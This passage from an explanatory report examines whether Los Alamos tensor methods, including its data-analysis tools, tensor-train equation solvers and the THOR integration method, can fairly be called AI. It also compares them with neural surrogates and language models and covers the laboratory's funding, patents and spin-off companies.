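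The group's login detector, pyCP-APR, fits this definition well because it builds a model from past records and uses it to flag improbable logins. With more records, it can usually fit a better model.

The neutron solver fits the definition of AI only on a very loose reading. It does predict whether a block of plutonium can sustain a chain reaction, and a person sets that objective. But the older code PARTISN makes the same prediction from the same kind of inputs, and few people would call it AI. Neither program improves with experience. A definition broad enough to include the tensor-train solver would also include PARTISN and most other scientific computing, so readers would learn nothing about the new method from the label.

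### Data analysis

The AI label is justified for tensor methods used in data analysis. The programs take in data on thousands of tumors, files or documents and return features that no programmer specified. Some, such as MalwareDNA, then apply these features to new cases. Researchers elsewhere also commonly treat non-negative factorization as unsupervised machine learning.

Much of machine learning began as statistics, so the objection that tensor factorization is old statistics under a fashionable name does not single it out. A skeptic could cite principal component analysis, which dates from 1901 and also extracts features without labels, but which nobody called AI for most of its history.

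Los Alamos National Laboratory's *SmartTensors AI Software for Big Data Analysis* advertises a forecasting suite "using neural networks". However, the eight programs offered for download on the page all factorize matrices or tensors, and none is described as a neural network. One of them, AdversarialTensors, uses factorization to protect other AI models against inputs manipulated by an attacker. The group did train a small neural network to choose the number of features, but the features come from the factorization.

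The 2021 release also stresses that the features are explainable. Explainability is an advantage of non-negative factors, but it has no bearing on whether a method is AI. A table of averages is easy to inspect too. The advantage does not extend to the solvers, whose cores nobody tries to interpret.

### Equation solvers

A tensor-train solver starts from an equation, boundary conditions, a grid and a tolerance, and has no training set. Tran and colleagues state that they used no experimental data sets for their elasticity solver and that all their numerical data came from their own simulations. The group builds its solvers from numerical analysis methods such as splines, upwinding and WENO.

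The best argument for calling the solvers AI is that they resemble physics-informed neural networks, which researchers routinely call machine learning. Like the solvers, these networks can work without example solutions. A program adjusts the network's parameters until its output satisfies the equation as closely as possible. AMEn, which solves linear equations in tensor-train form, also adjusts parameters, the entries of the cores, to reduce the remaining error in the equation. The two approaches can even describe the object in the same way. Tran and colleagues cite IGANets, which combine splines with physics-informed learning for structural analysis.

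AMEn resembles physics-informed networks, but so do methods much older than either. The finite element method, which engineers have used since the 1950s, also chooses the parameters of a flexible function so that it approximately satisfies an equation. Physics-informed networks count as AI mainly because they use a neural network, a kind of model that AI researchers developed. AMEn uses neither a neural network nor data, so there is little reason to classify it differently from other iterative solvers.

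Tensor-train operator inference, one of the group's methods for equations, learns from data from earlier simulations and so meets the legal definition of machine learning. Because the distinction depends on what a program does with data, the group's neutron, fluid and elasticity solvers count as numerical analysis instead.

### THOR

Cross interpolation seems to give THOR a better claim to being called AI than the neutron solver. Waintal and colleagues call cross interpolation a learning algorithm, and Grimm and colleagues describe it as "a data-driven approach". The way it chooses which tensor entries to evaluate next resembles the active learning that produced the training data for argon.

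The 2025 method for crystals, however, omits the search because the researchers choose the crossing points themselves. The group's solvers for gases and curved solids do use an adaptive search, so this argument fits them better than THOR. In their alloy method of November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev restored the search only for a small part of the energy.

Adaptive sampling would not be enough to make tensor methods AI. Ordinary integration routines have long placed extra points where a function changes quickly, and their users do not call them AI.

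The link to machine-learned potentials is also weaker than the release suggests. Only the argon test used a neural network, HIP-NN, which supplied energies to both the reference simulation and the tensor train. If using such a network made THOR AI, molecular dynamics would also count as AI.

The 2025 method is therefore numerical integration, and "THOR AI" is a misleading name for it because it suggests a trained model. The method's accuracy depends on the rank and on how much of the coupling between atoms the approximation leaves out.

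### Comparison with neural networks and language models

Neural networks at the laboratories often serve as surrogates, which learn to imitate a slower calculation. HIP-NN, for example, imitates quantum chemistry calculations. Language models have a much wider range of uses, from answering questions to writing programs.

| | Tensor-train solver | Neural surrogate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
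| What it needs first | an equation and a grid | results of earlier calculations | training on very large amounts of text |
| How users can check it | remaining error in the equation, finer grids | cases held back from training | cited sources, tests of its code, proof checkers |
| Where it works best | problems with low rank | cases similar to the training data | a very wide range of tasks |

The argon test shows how the two methods differ in their need for training data. HIP-NN had to be trained on quantum-chemistry results before it could predict an energy, whereas the tensor train needed no examples of solved integrals. The tensor train did require the location of the peak, which limits it to crystals.

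Tensor-train solvers also control errors better than neural surrogates do, though not completely. A user can limit the error of each rounding step in advance. For time-dependent neutron problems, Adak and colleagues prove a bound on the final error that depends on the error left at each time step. But they have not proved that TT-BUG, their fastest method, keeps those errors small, and cross interpolation has no general guarantee. With a neural surrogate, a user can check how well the predicted solution satisfies the equation, but if the fit is poor, the usual remedies are more training or an ordinary solver.

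Neural surrogates may have the advantage on high-rank problems. A network trained on enough similar examples may still handle a slanted shock or an irregular mesh that a tensor train cannot. The group has compared its solvers mainly with full-grid programs and established codes such as PARTISN and OpenSn. These comparisons don't show how the solvers would perform against a trained surrogate, particularly when engineers need thousands of similar solutions and can spread the training effort over all of them.

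The group has so far used language models alongside its tensor methods, as it did with GPT-4 in SMART-SLIC. A language model could also write or test a tensor-train solver, but it would still need some numerical method to calculate the flux at trillions of points.

### The Energy Department and other tensor groups

Los Alamos is a national laboratory of the US Department of Energy. The chapter of law that defines AI also provides for an AI research program at the department. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is newer and more prominent. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he describes AI development as a race for global dominance and directs the department to build a platform that trains scientific models on federal data and uses AI agents to test hypotheses.

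The group's text and security software comes closest to this program because it learns from large collections of data. The solvers could also help, for example by producing training data for surrogates or checking a surrogate's predictions on low-rank problems, although they are neither trained models nor agents.

Sandia National Laboratories, another Energy Department laboratory with a long record in tensor methods, has used plainer language. *Tensor Toolbox for MATLAB v. 3.0* (Kolda, Bader and colleagues, 2017) describes software for storing and factorizing tensors and displaying the results, with applications from chemistry to network analysis. It mentions neither AI nor machine learning. Two of the developers, Eric Chi and Tamara Kolda, had derived the fitting method that Los Alamos later used in pyCP-APR and presented as part of an AI platform. Some of the difference in language comes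 from date and audience, since Sandia's text is a 2017 software record and Los Alamos was writing for the press and possible customers.

Others outside Los Alamos also use the label. The *Report on the second Toulouse Tensor Workshop* (2026) lists Marco Trenti of Tensor AI Solutions, a German startup that works on explainable AI and tensor networks. He develops algorithms for tensor-network machine learning, in which the tensor network is the model that learns from data. The survey of tensor networks by Cichocki and colleagues, which Truong and his coauthors cite, appeared in a machine-learning journal. Tensor trains represent large arrays, and researchers can use them for AI or for ordinary numerical work.

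### Funding, patents and companies

The laboratory paid for much of the research through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the internal research fund of US national laboratories. These are the projects that the researchers and the laboratory name:

| LDRD project | Work it supported |
|---|---|
| Tensor Networks: Robust Unsupervised Machine Learning for Big-Data Analytics (2019–2021) | SmartTensors |
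| 20230067DR | the 2025 paper behind THOR |
| 20260495ER | the 2026 elasticity solver |

Kim Rasmussen co-led the first project, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tensor Team*. LDRD also supported the 2024 neutron work, and the laboratory provided computing time for it. Only the first project's title shows that the laboratory funded it as machine learning. The later projects' numbers don't indicate whether the laboratory regarded them as AI or as applied mathematics.

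Los Alamos National Laboratory says its text software determines the number of topics with a method the laboratory has patented. The laboratory also has a provisional patent for ALERTs, a tool that compares new data with an archive of known signatures and can flag data that match none of them. The U.S. patent office does not examine provisional applications, which reserve a filing date for up to a year. Both filings cover data analysis methods that find or use latent features, the part of the group's work that best fits the AI label.

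The laboratory also combined the two kinds of work in a single product. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *SLIC.AI* (2024) offers a suite of tools, mainly for intelligence and counterintelligence, for licensing or as the basis for a startup. It describes the suite as a full prototype with thoroughly tested components. Most of the page covers text mining, anomaly detection and knowledge graphs that help language models avoid invented facts. But it also credits SLIC.AI with the yottabyte compression of the neutron equations, although that work has no obvious use in intelligence analysis.

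This kind of packaging probably explains much of why the solvers came to be called AI. The same researchers worked on the solvers and the data software, both use tensor trains, and the laboratory had already built a reputation for the data software as AI, including an R&D 100 award. The available documents do not record an explicit decision to classify equation solving as AI.

SLIC.AI later appeared as the name of a company, SLIC.AI LLC in Santa Fe, which Oleg Korobkin and Ted Sariyski list as their affiliation in the November 2026 paper on neutrons. The shared name does not show whether the company licensed the laboratory's technology. On the same paper, Alexandrov lists Tensor Medium Inc in Fort Worth, Texas, and the University of New Mexico. Radoslav Vuchkov lists Sandia, and Dibyendu Adak lists the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur.

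Alexandrov's other November paper, on alloys, lists only the university as an affiliation. The August 2026 elasticity paper lists Duc Truong and Rasmussen in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, so tensor-train research continues both at the laboratory and outside it. None of these three papers' abstracts mentions AI.
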